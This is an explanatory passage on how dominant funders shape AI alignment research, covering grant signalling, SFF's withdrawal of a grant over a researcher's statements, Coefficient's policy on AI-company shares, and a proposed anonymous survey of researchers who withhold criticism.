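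The funder also knew that its grants sent a signal, and explained in 2017 that it had kept the first one small partly to avoid implying a stronger endorsement than it intended. Other donors may treat a large funder's grant as a recommendation, as new venture investors do when an existing investor invests again. A dominant funder can therefore help keep a direction going by attracting other donors as well as through its own money, even if it privately considers the direction a long shot.

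The clearest recent example of a funder reacting to a grantee's statements comes from SFF, which is much smaller than Coefficient. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a researcher's recommended grant, calling his public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a faster grant through SFF's speculation programme. The organisation that runs SFF's rounds says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

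SFF did not say it was punishing criticism of a research direction. But other applicants may be unsure which controversial statements SFF would accept, and some may avoid making ones that it would have accepted. This effect would be stronger with a funder they could not replace.

Critics outside the funders have less to lose but also less information. An outside analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants covered those in the database, but not unpublished grants, rejected applications or the reasons for each decision. The funder has that information, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable account. An outsider's count and a funder's explanation are therefore most useful together, especially where the funder gives figures that others can check.

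According to Manifund, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures will by default donate any shares they get from investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's AI policy funding stays independent of any financial interest in those companies. The policy removes one reason for Coefficient to favour a company, but it does not change how much grantees depend on Coefficient.

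Coefficient is also looking for more donors and expanding its advice to major philanthropists, though new donors who follow that advice will not help researchers who disagree with Coefficient's judgement. The Astralis Foundation addresses dependence differently, by pooling money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and accepting nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

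An anonymous survey could reach researchers who keep their doubts private. It would have to ask whether they had withheld criticism of a direction, what they feared would happen, and how much of their income came from one funder. It would also need a comparison group, because Rohrer and colleagues found that scientists often keep doubts to themselves for reasons unrelated to funders. If 40% of dependent researchers and 25% of others had withheld criticism, the survey would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Alignment is a small field, so a large share of its researchers would have to reply, and they would have to trust that the funder could never identify them.
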